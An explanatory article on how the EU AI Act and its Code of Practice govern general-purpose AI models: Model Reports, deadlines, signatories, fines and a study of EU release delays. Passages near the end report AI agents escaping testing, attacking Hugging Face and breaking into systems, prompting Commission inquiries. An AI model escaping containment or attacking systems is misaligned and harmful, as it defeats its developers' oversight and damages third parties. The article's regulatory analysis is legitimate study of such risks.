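The rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and many other products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". In the Act, this means a risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of California's figure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have such models. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore face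 the stricter EU duties but would not have to publish a transparency report in California.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These models include Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

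### How the Code turns duties into steps

Under the Act, developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code describes how to do this. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments on safety and security. A company that follows them takes these steps with a new model:

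1. It writes a safety framework and approves it at least two weeks before the model reaches the market.
2. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.
3. Before release, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
4. It sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.
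5. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents.

Every assessment has to cover at least weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four areas.

The company also needs outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. It should give them enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days.

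### What the Model Report contains

Many system cards leave out information that the Code requires in a Model Report, including:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind;
- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with the methods of scoring and elicitation;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the versions on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ;
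- how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models;
- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had, and any available reports by the outside evaluators;
- the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months.

The random samples are especially useful because a company can't pick the most flattering ones. They could also show that a model failed a hacking test only because the testing software cut off its answers. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five are too few.

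The item on the company's own use would give the regulator some of the information about internal deployment that outsiders lack. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that Opus 4.6 had helped debug its own evaluations, whereas the Code requires signatories to describe such use to the AI Office. But the full report is due only when the model reaches the market, and staff may have used it for months by then.

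### When the report is due

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. The rules on Model Reports contain no exemption for "preview" or "experimental" releases.

A company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must then provide an interim report without delay, justifying the decision to go ahead and describing any developments that change the wider risk picture. The interim report doesn't have to include the full test results, so the AI Office may have to wait up to three weeks for all the evidence supporting the company's decision.

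The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the regulator gets an interim report first, which is about as long as the delay Google's critics objected to in early 2025. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the model's launch, which would have been one day over the limit. OpenAI published its card for Deep Research 14 business days after people in the EU first got access, which would have been within the limit. Both cards, however, were public documents and came out before the Code existed.

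### Updates, and models similar to safe ones

A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. More training, new tools, more computing power per answer or a serious incident could provide such grounds. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

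The mention of extra computing could bring in variants such as GPT-5.5 Pro, but the company still judges whether the change matters enough.

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The older model must have been through the full process, or have reached the market before the Code's publication. The company then has to show, for the risk in question, that:

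- it doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company doesn't need outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary for such a model. It must still give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model qualifies. If the older model stops counting as safe, the company has six months to find another comparison or complete the steps it skipped.

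This is a reasonable way to reduce work on minor releases, but the allowance for older models is generous. OpenAI could in principle use GPT-4.1 as a safe reference, even though it never published a system card for that model, if there were no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The benchmark condition is much stricter. Google would have had difficulty meeting it for loss of control with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored well above Gemini 3 Pro on AI research tasks.

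### What regulators get and what the public may see

The Code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

| | Model Report for the AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| When the company owes one | For every systemic-risk model it places on the market | Only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Deadline | Market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | None |
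| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | A high-level description |
| What the company can remove | Only what national security law requires | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

This is similar to the tiered disclosure that Kolt and colleagues proposed. One of them, Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

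### Who signed, and what the others must do

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

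Meta refused to sign the Code. It said the Code would hold back innovation and criticised Europe's whole approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai aren't on the Commission's list of signatories either.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must demonstrate compliance in another way and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects them to explain how those measures meet the Act's duties, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It also warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code requires signatories to deliver a report by the day of release, but the FAQ doesn't say that non-signatories must do so.

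Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies signing the Code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But a signature is limited evidence of good practice, because a company can withdraw at any time and following the Code isn't conclusive proof that it has complied with the Act.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

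The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order companies to correct problems. The Commission can also restrict access to a model in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said on September 11 that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

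The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that maximum is €600 million, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. August 24 is more likely to be right because Mätzler represents companies covered by the rules and August 29 was a Saturday.

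One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training content. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate its model.

By October the Commission was also looking into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the three break-ins by Anthropic's models. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

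On November 6 the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code requires an initial report on a serious cyberattack within five days of the company learning that its model was involved, so the Commission's reliance on the press for some cases suggests that the reporting system isn't yet working well. But Virkkunen acknowledged that the companies may not have known about every incident.

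The Commission received the two companies' replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information so far.

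### Does the Act apply to a model that is still in testing?

Any formal case may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not those in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

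The Commission's position makes sense as policy, because an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is for sale, but it is less certain as a reading of the law. Under that reading, a company's duties would begin when its containment fails, although the useful precautions come earlier. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This fits the Code better, since signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks during development too. No court has ruled on either argument.

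The outcome matters for safety reports as well as incidents. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will have little power over a model until it reaches the market, which is also when the Model Report is due.

### Do reporting duties delay products?

Companies could respond to stricter rules by releasing models later in Europe or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, measures how often this has happened. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's availability in the EU and UK with its availability in the US, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

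Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The most capable models generally arrived on time. Of the models that topped Epoch's Capabilities Index, none reached the UK late and only one reached the EU late. Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days late, though European developers could use the model through the API from the start.

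The researchers tentatively identified regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, or 82%. They attributed nine cases to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release.

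The UK results support this explanation. The UK also had delays, although it has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models.

The study hasn't been formally peer reviewed, and the reasons it gives for delays are the researchers' judgements, because companies don't always explain a delay. The data include only ten months in which the Act's duties applied and none in which the Commission could enforce them. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warn that enforcement could create barriers later. Comparing Europe with the US would also miss cases where a rule made a company postpone a launch everywhere.

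John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take the risk of such delays into account. That is sensible, but the study doesn't show that safety reports are a significant part of the problem. A data protection dispute can be about whether a company may train on certain data at all, which more staff may not resolve. A Model Report mostly requires the company to write up tests and decisions, and OpenAI already compiles internal reports of this kind before a launch. The 15-day extension should also keep the paperwork from delaying a release.

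The testing itself is more likely to cause a delay. Georgetown University's CSET considers the Code's approach to managing risk far more demanding than current industry practice. Twenty business days of outside evaluation would be hard to fit into a schedule that now allows three. Postponing a launch by a few weeks would be a loss for users, but it would give evaluators the time they have been asking for.

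GovAI found no case of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. Anthropic later withdrew Fable and the version of Mythos for trusted partners, which GovAI attributes to US export controls. It suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

### What outsiders learn from a confidential report

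Confidential reports may also leave outside researchers no better informed than before. Mistral signed the Code, but in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3. If that model poses systemic risk, Mistral should have given the AI Office a full Model Report. The public can't tell whether it did, whether the report was on time, or whether the tests were any good.

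Secrecy has benefits too. A company can give a regulator transcripts from testing a model on biological weapons that it couldn't responsibly publish, and it may be more candid about failures if competitors won't read about them. An official can also compare several companies' reports and notice a risk they all missed. The Code lets outside evaluators control the publication of their own findings, subject to existing confidentiality agreements.

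These benefits depend on whether the AI Office has the staff and skill to check what it receives. In a November 2026 open letter, The Future Society and other groups objected that the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and set up a whistleblower reporting tool, which should help.

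The AI Office could also make the system more transparent without revealing anything dangerous. For each model, it could publish the date it received the Model Report, whether the company used the 15-day extension, and which version of the model the report describes. Researchers still couldn't check the tests, but they could see which companies report on time.
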